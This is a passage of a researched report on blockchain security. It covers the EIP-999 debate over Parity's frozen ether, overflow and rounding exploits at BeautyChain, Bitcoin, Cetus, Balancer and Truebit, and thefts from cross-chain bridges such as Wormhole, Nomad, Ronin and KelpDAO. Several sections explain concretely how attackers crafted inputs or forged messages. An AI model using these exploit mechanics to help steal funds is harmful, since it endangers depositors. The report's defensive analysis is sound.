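Only a hard fork could restore the library. In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed one in an Ethereum improvement proposal, EIP-999. *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (Schoedon, 2018) suggested that the network put a corrected library, which nobody could claim or destroy, at the old address. This would have made the wallets work again without moving any ether or changing the total supply.

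The proposed rescue was a smaller intervention than the 2016 hard fork, which had taken ether out of the thief's account. As one supporter pointed out on GitHub, nobody else claimed the money this time. Most opponents worried about precedent. They said that many other people had lost ether through mistakes, and that a network that rescued some of them would have to choose which ones. People with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would then have a reason to bribe whoever chose. Others objected that a rescue would reward Parity for skipping an outside audit.

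A general rule might have answered the complaint about favouritism. One suggestion was to let the original creator of any destroyed contract restore its exact code. Opponents objected that other people had written contracts assuming that destruction was final, and that the new rule might make those contracts unsafe. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have set up a standard procedure for recovering funds, but it had also met strong opposition. In the forum thread *EIP-999*, Schoedon observed that people had rejected EIP-867 because they did not want a regular process, and were now rejecting EIP-999 because it was a special case.

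Ether holders voted against the proposal in an online poll. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999* reported 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 neutral. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* reported the same 639 votes as 55% against, 39.4% in favour and 5.6% neutral, presumably because the poll weighted each vote by how much ether the voter held. The poll was not binding, and Schoedon had declined to endorse it.

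Even a narrow win would probably not have been enough. Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum developer, told Bitcoin Magazine that there were enough users on both sides to keep two chains alive. Crowdfund Insider's *Gavin Wood Says Parity Will Not Fork Ethereum to Restore Frozen Funds* reported that Parity's founders apologised after the vote and said they did not intend to fork Ethereum.

The DAO had held such a large share of all ether that many of the people who decided on its rescue had money in it. The Parity victims were a small minority. In their 2025 plan, they argued that the network would have intervened long ago if 60% of users had been affected. They have an interest in saying so, but the two votes are consistent with their claim.

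### The ether since 2018

The ether is still in the wallets. At the start of December 2026 it was worth about $866 million, more than five times its value when devops199 destroyed the library. This valuation uses the price of $1,686 per ether shown on the page of Lyon (2026), *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*.

Wieczner (2019) reported in *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* that a routine upgrade might make it possible to recover the frozen ether, but it did not. The victims' 2025 plan would leave the frozen ether where it is. A council of 15 experts would examine claims from people who had lost ether to contract bugs and give them tokens, which they could gradually exchange for ether paid for out of transaction fees.

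Another proposal in 2026, *EIP-XXXX*, again sought to restore the library. It would put back the original code of any shared library that an outsider had destroyed in this way, if enough of the affected owners agreed. Anyone could presumably claim the restored library again, but a new owner could not repeat the damage, because Ethereum's self-destruct command can no longer delete an established contract.

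The proposal's supporters want a decision before Ethereum starts its planned removal of long-dormant accounts from its active records, which could include the frozen wallets. Until now, the Parity victims have had no deadline like the one that forced a decision on The DAO. One of the first people to reply to the proposal predicted that developers would give it little attention because of the precedent it would set.

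## Case reports: integer overflow and rounding errors

Many smart contracts have lost money through errors in ordinary arithmetic. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits (binary digits), so a result too large to fit overflows, and whole-number calculations drop fractions. Attackers have exploited both limits. An overflow made a token collapse in 2018, and two exchanges each lost more than $100 million in 2025, one through a faulty overflow check and the other through rounding.

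### BeautyChain, 2018

Integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the number of bits used to store it. Eight bits can represent the numbers from 0 to 255, so if a program adds 1 to 255 and keeps only eight bits, it gets 0. Ethereum normally uses 256 bits, so its numbers wrap round to 0 at 2^256, which is about 1.2 × 10^77. Honest payments never come close to that size, but the caller of a contract chooses its inputs and can make them that large.

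BeautyChain was a project with its own token, BEC, and a contract that recorded who held how much of it. The contract's batch-transfer function let a holder send the same amount to several people at once:

1. It multiplied the number of recipients by the amount for each, to get the total.
2. It checked that the sender's balance was at least the total.
3. It subtracted the total from the sender's balance.
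4. It added the amount to each recipient's balance.

On 22 April 2018, an attacker asked to send 2^255 units to each of two recipients. The total should have been 2^256, which wraps round to 0 in 256-bit arithmetic. The balance check passed because every balance is at least 0. The function then subtracted 0 from the sender's balance and credited each recipient with the full 2^255. With eight-bit numbers, sending 128 to each of two people would have the same effect.

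The faulty line was the multiplication in the first step. Sha (2018) pointed out in *Why you should verify the tokens you own* that the programmers had used SafeMath on nearby lines but not on this one. SafeMath is a library whose functions stop the transaction if a result overflows. Sha thought a careless auditor would have seen those calls and assumed that the whole function was safe. The published accounts of the attack do not mention an audit.

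BEC's price on the exchange OKEx fell by more than 90% in an hour. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, put the loss at about $900 million. That is presumably what all the tokens were worth before the crash, and the attacker can only have made a small part of it. The security company PeckShield detected the transfers at 03:28 UTC, according to its advisory in Seebug's *New batchOverflow Bug in Multiple ERC20 Smart Contracts (CVE-2018–10299)* (2018). OKEx suspended trading less than five hours later and, according to CoinGeek, cancelled some of that day's trades.

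The contract had a pause switch for batch transfers, but the attacker needed only one transaction, and pausing could not undo it. PeckShield found the same flaw in more than a dozen other token contracts. It tried to contact the teams behind them and complained that Ethereum had no established way to repair such contracts. *CVE-2018-10299* (2018), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warned that attackers could still use the bug against other tokens or through other exchanges.

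One of those other tokens, SmartMesh, collapsed the same week. Its programmer had written an overflow check, but it covered two other additions in the function. The attacker made the unchecked sum of the payment and the fee wrap round to 0.

### Bitcoin, 2010

Bitcoin had suffered a similar attack eight years earlier. Its scripts are much simpler than Ethereum's contracts, but the bug was in the software that every node used to check payments. A Bitcoin transaction spends coins (its inputs) and pays out amounts (its outputs), which must not add up to more than the inputs. The software stored each amount as a 64-bit integer that could be negative, with a maximum of about 92.2 billion bitcoins. It rejected negative outputs but did not check whether the sum of all the outputs fitted into 64 bits.

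On 15 August 2010 someone spent half a bitcoin in a transaction with two outputs, each just below the maximum. The sum of the outputs wrapped round to minus 0.01 bitcoin, which was less than the input, so the nodes accepted the transaction in block 74638. It created about 184 billion bitcoins in a system that should never have more than 21 million.

Forum user lfm reported the bug in the thread *overflow bug SERIOUS*, and Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, wrote a fix. The new software rejected any output above 21 million bitcoins, and any transaction as soon as the running total of its outputs passed 21 million, so the sum could never get near the 64-bit limit. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, the new version came out within five hours of the discovery.

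The new software also had to get rid of the coins. Upgraded nodes rejected block 74638 and everything after it, and started a rival chain from the block before. Bitcoin nodes follow the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, so the repair depended on enough people switching. Satoshi asked users to stop producing blocks on the bad chain. One forum member thought the community was already "too big and distributed" for quick voluntary action. About three hours after the release, however, Satoshi reported that more than half of the nodes in contact had upgraded. The good chain took the lead at block 74691, and nodes running the old software then followed it too. Ordinary payments from the bad chain went back into the queue.

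At first, users who upgraded had to delete their copy of the ledger by hand and download it again. Satoshi explained the next day that there had not been time to write an automatic switch carefully enough. This was a wise choice, given what happened when Ethereum's developers wrote more ambitious emergency code for The DAO.

The bug broke a very simple rule, that nobody may pay out more than they put in. A less expressive language for users would not have prevented it, because users' programs were not involved. The same mistake can occur in any machine that enforces a limit by adding up numbers, including a chip that counts operations towards a compute cap.

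### Checked arithmetic by default

After BeautyChain, Solidity programmers still had to remember to use SafeMath on every line that needed it. Solidity 0.8.0, announced in December 2020 (Solidity, 2020), made overflow checks the default. If the result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or exponentiation does not fit, the program now stops and undoes its changes. Programmers who want the old behaviour have to put the calculation in a block marked "unchecked". BeautyChain's multiplication would have failed harmlessly under the new rule. Vyper, another language for Ethereum contracts, already had such checks (*TokenHook*, 2021).

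Overflow checks use extra gas. Ethernal puts a single addition at about 79 gas with the check and 3 without, a large increase, though Solidity's documentation describes the increase as slight. Programmers therefore still have a reason to turn the checks off. Some calculations, such as those in cryptography, also need numbers to wrap around.

The new default also has gaps. It does not check conversions to smaller types, because the Solidity team thought programmers might not expect a check there. In an example from Safe Contract Lab's *Arithmetic & Logic Errors*, converting 258 to an eight-bit number gives 2 and no error. Solidity does not check shifts either, which move a number's bits left or right and are a quick way to multiply or divide by a power of two.

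The largest gap was in contracts already on the blockchain, which did not gain the checks because the compiler adds them when it translates a program. The compiler team also said it does not usually add fixes to older versions, so anyone who kept using one continued to produce code without the checks.

### Cetus, May 2025

Cetus is an exchange on Sui, a blockchain whose contracts use the language Move. Like Solidity, Move stops a program if an addition or multiplication overflows, but does not check left shifts. Cetus therefore relied on a hand-written check, which was wrong.

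The exchange works through pools, each of which holds two kinds of token and trades one for the other at a price it calculates. Users can deposit tokens in return for a share of the pool and redeem that share later. When a user asks for a share of a certain size, the contract calculates how many tokens they must deposit.

One step of this calculation shifts a number 64 bits to the left, which multiplies it by 2^64. The result fits into 256 bits only if the number is below 2^192. The check should have rejected every number from 2^192 up, but it rejected only those above 2^256 − 2^192, so almost every number that was too large got through.

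The mistake is easier to see in decimal. Suppose a machine that can hold five digits has to multiply by 100. That is safe only for numbers below 1,000, but the faulty check rejects only numbers above 99,000, so 1,003 passes. The result should be 100,300, but the machine has no room for the first digit and keeps 00,300.

On 22 May 2025 an attacker pushed down the pool's price with a flash swap, a loan that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker then requested a share of about 2^113 units, chosen to bring the number to just over 2^192. The shift cut off the top of the result and left a small remainder. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) showed that the contract then required a deposit of one unit of a token. After redeeming the share for real tokens, the attacker repaid the loan and kept the rest. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source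 library* reported a loss of about $223 million across all the pools.

In early 2023, the audit company OtterSec found a related bug in a version of the code for another blockchain, Aptos. That version did not check the shift at all. OtterSec recommended a checked version, which solved the problem there. When the developers moved the code to Sui a couple of months later, they introduced the wrong threshold in the checking function. OtterSec and a second company, MoveBit, audited the Sui version and missed the error. A third, Zellic, found nothing serious in April 2025, a month before the theft. Dedaub suggests that the mathematical library may have been outside the scope of Zellic's audit. A reviewer who saw a call to a function named "checked" also had little reason to inspect the function's code.

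Cetus noticed the attack within ten minutes and paused trading, according to crypto.news. By then, the money had already left the pools. ChainCatcher described how the developers later fixed the check by correcting the threshold and changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal".

The attacker moved about $61 million to Ethereum, leaving $162 million in two accounts on Sui. Sui's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, changed a configuration file so that their software would reject anything from the attacker. They held no formal vote, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*. The validators only had to check who had sent a transaction, whereas the freeze planned for The DAO required running a program first.

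Returning the money required a change to Sui's own rules, and this time validators voted on it. Sui Foundation's *SIP 68* proposed adding two special transactions to the next software release, with the attacker's addresses and the destination written into the code. They would move the stolen assets, without the attacker's signature, to a multisig account controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and OtterSec. Validators voted in proportion to the coins that they and their backers had staked, and Cyfrin notes that the foundation's own stake did not count. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) reported that validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. According to The Defiant, fewer than 1% voted against, and the vote closed on 29 May, after two of the planned seven days. Cetus covered the missing $61 million from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

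The network took a week to approve the recovery, and the chain did not split. Sui acted faster than Ethereum had in 2016 because its validators coordinated a freeze within hours. Critics of the freeze objected that validators could use the same power to block anyone's account at short notice.

### Balancer, November 2025

The theft from Balancer on 3 November 2025 did not involve an integer overflow. Balancer is another exchange that works through pools, and most of the affected pools were designed for assets that trade at a nearly constant rate. One example is a pool of ether and osETH, a token that represents deposited ether and is worth slightly more than ether itself.

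To compare two such tokens, the contract multiplies an amount by an exchange rate. The result is often a fraction, which the contract has to round to a whole number of units. The safe practice is to round in the pool's favour, with the trader's payment rounded up and the pool's payment rounded down, but Balancer's code always rounded down.

Rounding down makes almost no difference to large amounts. In an example from Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues at OpenZeppelin (2025), the rate is about 1.058. For 17 million units, rounding loses about one part in 19 million. But 17 units are worth 17.99, which the contract rounds down to 17, so the whole difference in value between the two tokens disappears.

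A unit of ether is a billionth of a billionth of a coin, so nobody could get rich from one such error. The attacker used the errors to distort a price. Balancer had a batch function that carried out a list of trades and settled only the net amounts at the end. With it, the attacker could sell pool tokens, which represent shares in a pool, before owning any. The attacker sold enough of them to take nearly all the assets out of a pool, and then repeated a cycle of three trades:

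1. The first trade brought the pool to a balance at which rounding would do the most damage, often 18 units.
2. The second traded 17 units at the wrongly rounded cost.
3. The third restored the balances for the next round.

Each cycle lowered the contract's calculated price for its pool tokens. If each cycle cut the price by 5%, for example, sixty cycles would cut it by about 95%. The attacker could then buy back the pool tokens cheaply, settle the batch and keep the assets. Brener and colleagues note that a check in the pricing formula would have blocked such large shifts if the pool had held its normal balances.

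Balancer's programmers knew about the rounding. They wrote in a comment beside the faulty line that the two sides of a trade ought to round in different directions, but that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". In an earlier version of the comment, they had added that there was no rounding error unless somebody replaced the function that supplied the multipliers. In July and September 2021 the developers replaced that function for several new types of pool, so that the multipliers included exchange rates. The line was safe only if the function was not replaced, but this condition was recorded only in the comment, where no compiler could enforce it, and the developers later deleted that part of the comment.

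Four companies had audited Balancer's code, each with a different scope. OpenZeppelin's second audit ended on 10 September 2021, and ten days later the developers added the type of pool that suffered most of the attacks. OpenZeppelin has an interest in stressing this, but anyone can check the dates in the public code. Its auditors had seen the rounding line in their first review, when the line was still harmless. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) concluded that the simple rule of rounding in the protocol's favour no longer catches every case, and that developers also need to document and test their invariants.

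An attacker exploited a rounding error to take $128.64 million from Balancer in under 30 minutes, according to Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*. The flawed code had been public for more than four years. Balancer's developers could pause a pool only during a limited period, and the attacker chose pools whose period had ended, according to TodayOnChain's *Balancer identifies rounding error as root cause of multi-chain DeFi exploit*. Because of the time limit, depositors did not have to trust the developers with a permanent off switch, but nobody could stop the theft.

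AMBCrypto reported that Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, recovered $12.8 million through a hard fork, and that StakeWise, the issuer of osETH, recovered about $20 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) later put total recoveries at about $45 million of the more than $125 million stolen from Balancer and projects that had copied its code.

### Truebit, January 2026

On 8 January 2026 an attacker took about $26.6 million from the blockchain project Truebit by exploiting an integer overflow. Truebit's contract created TRU tokens and sold them for ether, and its price calculation included an addition with no overflow check. The security company SlowMist, quoted in FinanceFeeds' *Overflow Error Blamed for Massive $26M Truebit Smart Contract Exploit*, found that the developers had used Solidity 0.6.10, which does not add such checks.

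The attacker asked for so many tokens that the sum in the price calculation overflowed and the price came out as 0. Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* estimates that the attacker got about 240 million tokens. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* shows that the attacker exchanged them for 8,535 ether in the same transaction. A second attacker took roughly $250,000 more, according to Rekt's *Truebit*, and the token lost almost all its value.

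Halborn noted that the contract was about five years old, so it dates from around the time Solidity 0.8 came out. The reports on the theft do not mention an audit. Truebit had not published the source code, so Verichains had to reconstruct it from the compiled version. Withholding source code discourages volunteers from looking for bugs, but a thief can still study the compiled code, which is on every node.

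Truebit's contract seems to have been upgradeable, because CertiK and Verichains list one address for the contract that users dealt with and another for the faulty code. If so, the developers could have fixed it by moving to a newer compiler at any point in those years. They could not have done so during the attack, because it took a single transaction.

DL News listed several other contracts from 2020 and 2021 that attackers had exploited in the preceding months. Many old contracts still hold a lot of money although nobody maintains them, and some developers suspect that attackers now use AI to search for them.

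### Beyond the default

Checked arithmetic would have stopped the attacks on BeautyChain and Truebit, which both relied on an ordinary sum or product in unprotected code. It made no difference to Cetus, whose language already had it, or to Balancer, where every result fitted within its integer type. Integer overflow has dropped from second to eighth place in a ranking of smart-contract risks by OWASP, a software security organisation, according to *integer overflow dropped from second to eighth risk after solidity 0.8*. A risk can fall in a ranking because others have grown, so the drop alone is weak evidence that overflows have become less common. But it fits the cases here, in which simple overflows survived in old code and newer code failed where the default checks did not apply.

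To prevent those other failures, programmers have to state what should be true of a particular contract, which is called an invariant. Bobadilla and colleagues tested this on 28 past exploits, including BeautyChain's, by adding an invariant to the original code and replaying each attack. BeautyChain's invariant capped the amount per recipient at the largest possible number divided by the number of recipients. The added invariants blocked all 28 attacks, and 98.3% of 108,637 earlier transactions still worked as before. But the people who wrote the invariants already knew how each attack had worked, and had up to eight hours for each case. Three automatic tools together found only 2 of the 28 invariants.

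## Case reports: thefts from cross-chain bridges

A cross-chain bridge locks assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another. Its main invariant is that the assets released should never exceed the assets locked. Neither of the bridge's contracts can check this alone, because a contract can read only its own chain's ledger. Each contract has to rely on messages about the other chain, and attackers have stolen billions of dollars by getting false messages accepted. In *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026) counted 48 successful attacks between January 2022 and August 2026, with total losses of $2.68 billion. The ten largest attacks account for 92.4% of those losses.

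### How a bridge works

Suppose Ann has 10 ether on Ethereum and wants to use them on Solana, another blockchain. She sends them to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks them and publishes a record of the deposit. Programs outside both chains watch for such records and report the deposit in a message to the bridge's contract on Solana. That contract checks the message and creates 10 tokens of "wrapped" ether for Ann, each a claim on one locked ether. When she wants her ether back, she destroys the tokens, and the Ethereum contract releases the ether after receiving a message from the Solana side.

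The contract on Solana can't look up the deposit, because the nodes that run it hold copies of Solana's ledger, not Ethereum's. If each node queried an outside server, the answers might differ and the nodes would then reach different results. Somebody therefore has to submit evidence of the deposit to the contract.

*Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that bridges test that evidence. Many require signatures from k of n known signers. Others check a mathematical proof that the record belongs to a block on the other chain. "Optimistic" bridges hold a message for a waiting period and accept it if nobody challenges it.

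A thief who gets 10 wrapped ether without depositing anything can exchange them for the ether that Ann locked. The bridge then holds too little ether to pay everyone, so whoever withdraws last takes the loss.

*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) separates bridge thefts caused by bugs, where the code didn't do what its programmers intended, from thefts where the code worked as intended but the attacker defeated the operators' setup of the bridge, for instance by stealing keys.

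### Faulty verification code

Poly Network, a bridge between Ethereum and several other chains, lost about $610 million in August 2021. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025) traces the theft to an unchecked call from a privileged contract. Poly's manager contract verified that an incoming message came from another chain, then called whatever contract the message named. One of the contracts it could call stored the public keys of the bridge's signers and accepted changes from the manager. The attacker sent a message naming this contract, replaced the signers' keys with a new one, and used it to sign the withdrawals.

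The attacker couldn't call the key-changing function by its real name, because the manager added its own list of parameters to the function name in the message. But Ethereum identifies functions by a four-byte fingerprint, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the attacker searched for an invented name with the right fingerprint and found one. As with Parity's wallets, a general forwarding rule had exposed a function that its programmers thought outsiders couldn't reach. The attacker returned nearly all the money within weeks.

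Wormhole connects Ethereum and Solana and relies on signatures from a group of "guardians". On 2 February 2022 an attacker created 120,000 wrapped ether on Solana without depositing any ether. Halborn valued the tokens at $326 million and found that an outdated function had let the attacker bypass the signature check.

Wormhole's contract on Solana used a separate program to check signatures. To confirm that this program had run, the contract read a system record of the current transaction. The caller supplied the record's location, and the contract read the record with an outdated function that did not check whether the location was the real one. The attacker supplied a fake record of a signature check that had never happened, and did not need to compromise the guardians' keys.

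The developers had corrected the function in their public code but had not yet updated the contract on Solana. According to *Wormhole Hack* (2022), an account of the incident, the attacker may have found the flaw by reading the history of code changes. When developers publish a fix before installing it, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

Jump Crypto, the company behind Wormhole, replaced all 120,000 ether the next day, as Sophos reported. A year later, it recovered $140 million by exploiting the contracts where the thief kept the money.

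BNB Bridge checked messages using proofs instead of asking signers to approve each one. A block can contain a fingerprint, called a root, that stands for a large set of records. To prove that a record belongs to the set, a user supplies the record and the other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches the root in the block, the record is genuine, provided the checking code is correct.

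In October 2022 an attacker forged such a proof. At each step of the calculation, the proof had a left slot and a right slot, and only one should have been filled. When both were filled, the code ignored the right slot when it calculated the root. The attacker could therefore put the fingerprint of an invented message there without changing the root, and another part of the code used that slot to confirm the message.

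The forged messages produced two million BNB, the chain's own currency, worth about $570 million. The chain's validators halted the whole network after only about $100 million had left it. They could limit the loss because most of the coins were still on a chain that a small group could halt.

A later case shows that verification can fail even when the signatures are genuine and the signers have kept control of their keys. In July 2026 an attacker took $7.44 million from the bridge between Ethereum and Verus, another blockchain. According to CertiK, the attacker got duplicate roots into otherwise legitimate statements, which Verus's notaries then signed. The notaries' software and the receiving contract on Ethereum interpreted the duplicates differently, and in the contract they overwrote the genuine root.

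Such flaws are common in bridge code. Wang and colleagues reviewed 588 audit reports on 36 bridge projects and found 1,482 flaws in the handling of messages from other chains. Almost half, 705, were failures to reject malformed or unsupported input. These are flaws that auditors reported, and it is unclear how many an attacker could have used. But the pattern makes sense, because programmers tend to think first about the messages they expect.

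### The Nomad update

Nomad was an optimistic bridge, so its contracts were supposed to hold each message for a waiting period during which anyone could object. On 1 August 2022 hundreds of people emptied it within hours by sending messages that nobody had proved.

gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, explained the flaw. Nomad's contract kept two tables. One listed each proven message with its root, and the other listed the acceptable roots and the time from which each was valid. Before acting on a message, the contract looked up the message's root in the first table and then checked it against the second.

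An unproven message had no entry in the first table, and on Ethereum, reading an empty entry returns zero without an error. During an upgrade, the developers had entered zero in the second table as an acceptable root, with a start time far enough in the past that the waiting period was already over. The contract therefore read the root of every unproven message as zero and accepted the message immediately.

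gmhacker.eth dates the upgrade that stored the zero to 21 April. FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, a complaint by the US consumer protection agency against Nomad's operator, blames a code update on 21 June that interacted with an existing entry. If both are right, the zero was probably harmless for two months, until the new code began to look up messages in this way. Someone who reviewed either change alone could have missed the problem.

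According to the complaint, the company made the June update in response to a security audit, but Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* points out that the vulnerable code was unaudited. The auditors had also raised a similar issue in June, and Rekt News' *Nomad Bridge* quotes their remark that Nomad's team had "misunderstood the issue".

The FTC also alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether the contract accepted valid messages. A single test with an unproven message would have revealed the flaw, which stayed in the live contract for 41 days after the June update.

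The first thief to exploit the Nomad bridge took 100 wrapped bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million. Others could then copy that transaction from the public ledger and replace the thief's address with their own, which took almost no skill. Behnke (2022), in *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, counted 960 transactions and 1,175 withdrawals, which reduced the bridge's holdings from $190.7 million to $1,794.

Nomad learned of the theft from a social media user, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. The bridge had no emergency stop, although the company's marketing had mocked the "absurdity" of letting $100 million leave without one. An engineer on a plane had to send code to a colleague in pieces over chat. The bridge was empty by the time they shut it down. The FTC puts the loss at about $186 million. Some of the people who copied the theft had meant to protect the money,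 and Nomad recovered about $37.5 million.

### Stolen signing keys

Ronin served players of the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge released money when five of nine validators signed. On 23 March 2022 an attacker used five of the validators' keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar) in two transactions. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million.

The attacker used a fake job offer to get into the systems of Sky Mavis, the company behind the game. The Block reported that this gave the attacker control of four validators. The fifth belonged to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attacker could therefore get all five signatures by breaking into one company.

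The operators discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. The loss was visible on Ethereum's ledger throughout. A program that compared the locked assets with the outstanding claims could have alerted them within minutes. The operators later said in Ronin's *Back to Building* they were restoring all users' funds.

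Harmony's bridge needed only two of five signatures. In June 2022 an attacker stole two keys and took about $100 million. Rekt News linked the theft to the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. The contracts at both bridges worked as written, so even proving their code correct would not have prevented the thefts.

### KelpDAO and the emergency freeze

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents deposited ether. Its bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero. The bridge released tokens when a single verifier, run by LayerZero, approved a message. On 18 April 2026 it released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in response to a message that nobody had sent. The contract on Ethereum accepted message number 308, while the contract on the sending chain had issued only 307.

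The attackers got the verifier to sign the false message without stealing its signing key. According to LayerZero's incident report, they tricked one of the company's developers on 6 March and used the stolen login credentials to enter its cloud systems. There they altered two of the servers that supplied the verifier with data about the other chain. These servers sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The attackers then overloaded an outside server that the verifier also used, leaving it with only the two they controlled. The verifier signed because all the data it could get matched the message.

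Security companies attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenZeppelin found no flaw in KelpDAO's contracts. Ahmadvand and colleagues classify the case as a failure of set-up, while Samiha and colleagues group it with forged proofs because the attackers defeated the component that verified messages.

A second, independent verifier would probably have blocked the theft. LayerZero says it had advised KelpDAO to use more than one. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's software, and that LayerZero had confirmed the defaults were appropriate. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) sets out both positions. Depositors could have seen the single-verifier setting on the public blockchain before the attack. LayerZero now refuses to act as the only required verifier for any bridge.

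KelpDAO paused its contracts within 46 minutes and blocked an attempt to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. But the attackers had already deposited most of the stolen tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about $200 million in ether against them. Aave's contracts priced the stolen tokens like any others, because nothing on the token shows whether its release was legitimate.

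Aave then stopped activity in wrapped ether on five chains, although the attackers had used only two of them. The affected markets had held more than $6.7 billion before the attack. Most of the people who could no longer withdraw had never used KelpDAO's bridge.

Three days after the theft, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain linked to Ethereum, seized 30,766 ether from the attackers, worth about $71 million. Nine of its 12 members supported the decision, according to ForkLog. The council did not have the attackers' key, so it used its power to upgrade Arbitrum's own bridge:

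1. It replaced the contract that receives messages from Ethereum with a version that had an extra function.
2. It used this function to send an unsigned message that appeared to come from the attackers' address and moved the ether to a frozen account.
3. It put the original contract back.

The council thus recovered the money by forging a message, as the attackers had. BlockSec thought the decision was right, but pointed out that the council could move anyone's assets on Arbitrum in the same way, and that only its governance rules prevent this. By 22 April the attackers had dispersed or were dispersing about 46% of the proceeds, about 31% had been frozen or intercepted, and the rest had not moved.

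### The thefts of autumn 2026

Samiha and colleagues recorded 19 bridge attacks in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any full year since 2022. The median loss was $4.3 million, compared with $90 million in 2022. Judging whether a typical bridge has become safer would also require knowing how many bridges were running and how much they held.

The thefts have continued, and in most recent cases the public knows what the attacker did but not what made it possible. Chainflip, a service for swapping assets between chains, lost $12 million in November. According to Molly White, who keeps a public record of cryptocurrency failures, the thief's transaction carried a signature from Chainflip's own key. 150 validators each hold a share of that key, which changes every three days, and 100 of them must cooperate to sign. Chainflip says it knows how the key was exposed but has not published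 the explanation. Stealing 100 shares separately within three days seems unlikely, so the validators may have had a common weakness.

Hydration, a lending platform with its own blockchain, lost about $2.23 million in early December. The attacker forged a price update in Wormhole's message system to make a small deposit appear to be worth billions of dollars, then borrowed against it. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* does not explain how the forgery passed the checks.

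Even less is public about two other thefts in November. White reported in *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million* that an attacker created CYBER tokens on Solana, unlocked 5.21 million of them on Ethereum and sold them for about $990,000. At Fusionist, a gaming project, an attacker created about 10 quadrillion tokens, and a researcher traced $1.87 million in proceeds (White, *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million*). Faulty code or a stolen key could explain either theft.

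ApeChain's bridge, by contrast, apparently worked correctly during a theft in December. A known bug elsewhere on the chain let an attacker double a balance 28 times, from 1 token to 268 million. The attacker then sent 138 million tokens, worth almost $10 million, to Ethereum through the official bridge, whose message accurately described a transfer from a false balance.

| Case | Year | Loss | What failed | Code or keys | Recovered |
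|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Network | 2021 | About $610M | Limits on which contracts a message could call | Code | Nearly all, returned by the attacker |
| Wormhole | 2022 | $326M | Signature check | Code | $140M; Jump Crypto had already covered the whole loss |
| Ronin | 2022 | About $622M | Five of nine signing keys | Keys | Operators said they were restoring users' funds |
| Harmony | 2022 | About $100M | Two of five signing keys | Keys | No large recovery reported |
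| Nomad | 2022 | About $186M | Update that made zero count as proven | Code | About $37.5M |
| BNB Bridge | 2022 | About $570M created | Proof check | Code | All but about $100M stopped on the chain |
| KelpDAO | 2026 | $292M | Data supplied to the only verifier | Neither (set-up) | About $71M seized by 22 April |
| Verus | 2026 | $7.44M | Interpretation of signed data | Code | None reported |
| Chainflip | 2026 | $12M | Signing key | Keys, apparently | None reported |
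| Cyber | 2026 | About $0.99M | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Fusionist | 2026 | $1.87M | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Hydration | 2026 | About $2.23M | Check on price messages | Undisclosed | None reported |

### Rules that rely on reports from other machines

A guarantee processor enforcing a cap on training compute would be in much the same position as a bridge contract, because it would depend on reports about other chips that it cannot observe. Signatures would show which device sent each report, but a report with a genuine signature can still be false, as at KelpDAO, or the receiving software can misread it, as at Verus.

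Requiring more signatures helps only if the signers can fail separately. At Ronin, five signatures depended on one company's security. Two verifiers that get their data from the same server offer little more protection than one, even if different organisations hold the keys. A treaty that requires approval from several states would have the same weakness if they all relied on one company's monitoring software.

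One useful safeguard doesn't depend on detecting false messages. A bridge can limit how much money leaves in a given period, whatever the messages say. Ahmadvand and colleagues express the limit on losses as

loss ≤ min(V, C + r × t),

where V is everything the bridge holds, C is the amount that may leave at once, r is the rate at which that allowance refills, and t is the time until somebody stops the bridge. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, they calculate that Ronin and KelpDAO would each have lost about $1.04 million. One hour is optimistic for Ronin, whose operators took six days to notice. But even with that delay, the formula gives a loss of at most $7 million, about 1% of what the thief took.

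The limit matters because a pause can come too late. KelpDAO's operators reacted within 46 minutes, but the $292 million had already left in a single transaction. The limit also prevents an honest user from moving $2 million at once. It works only if it covers every way out of the bridge and the attacker cannot remove it, so the power to change the limit needs at least as much protection as the money.

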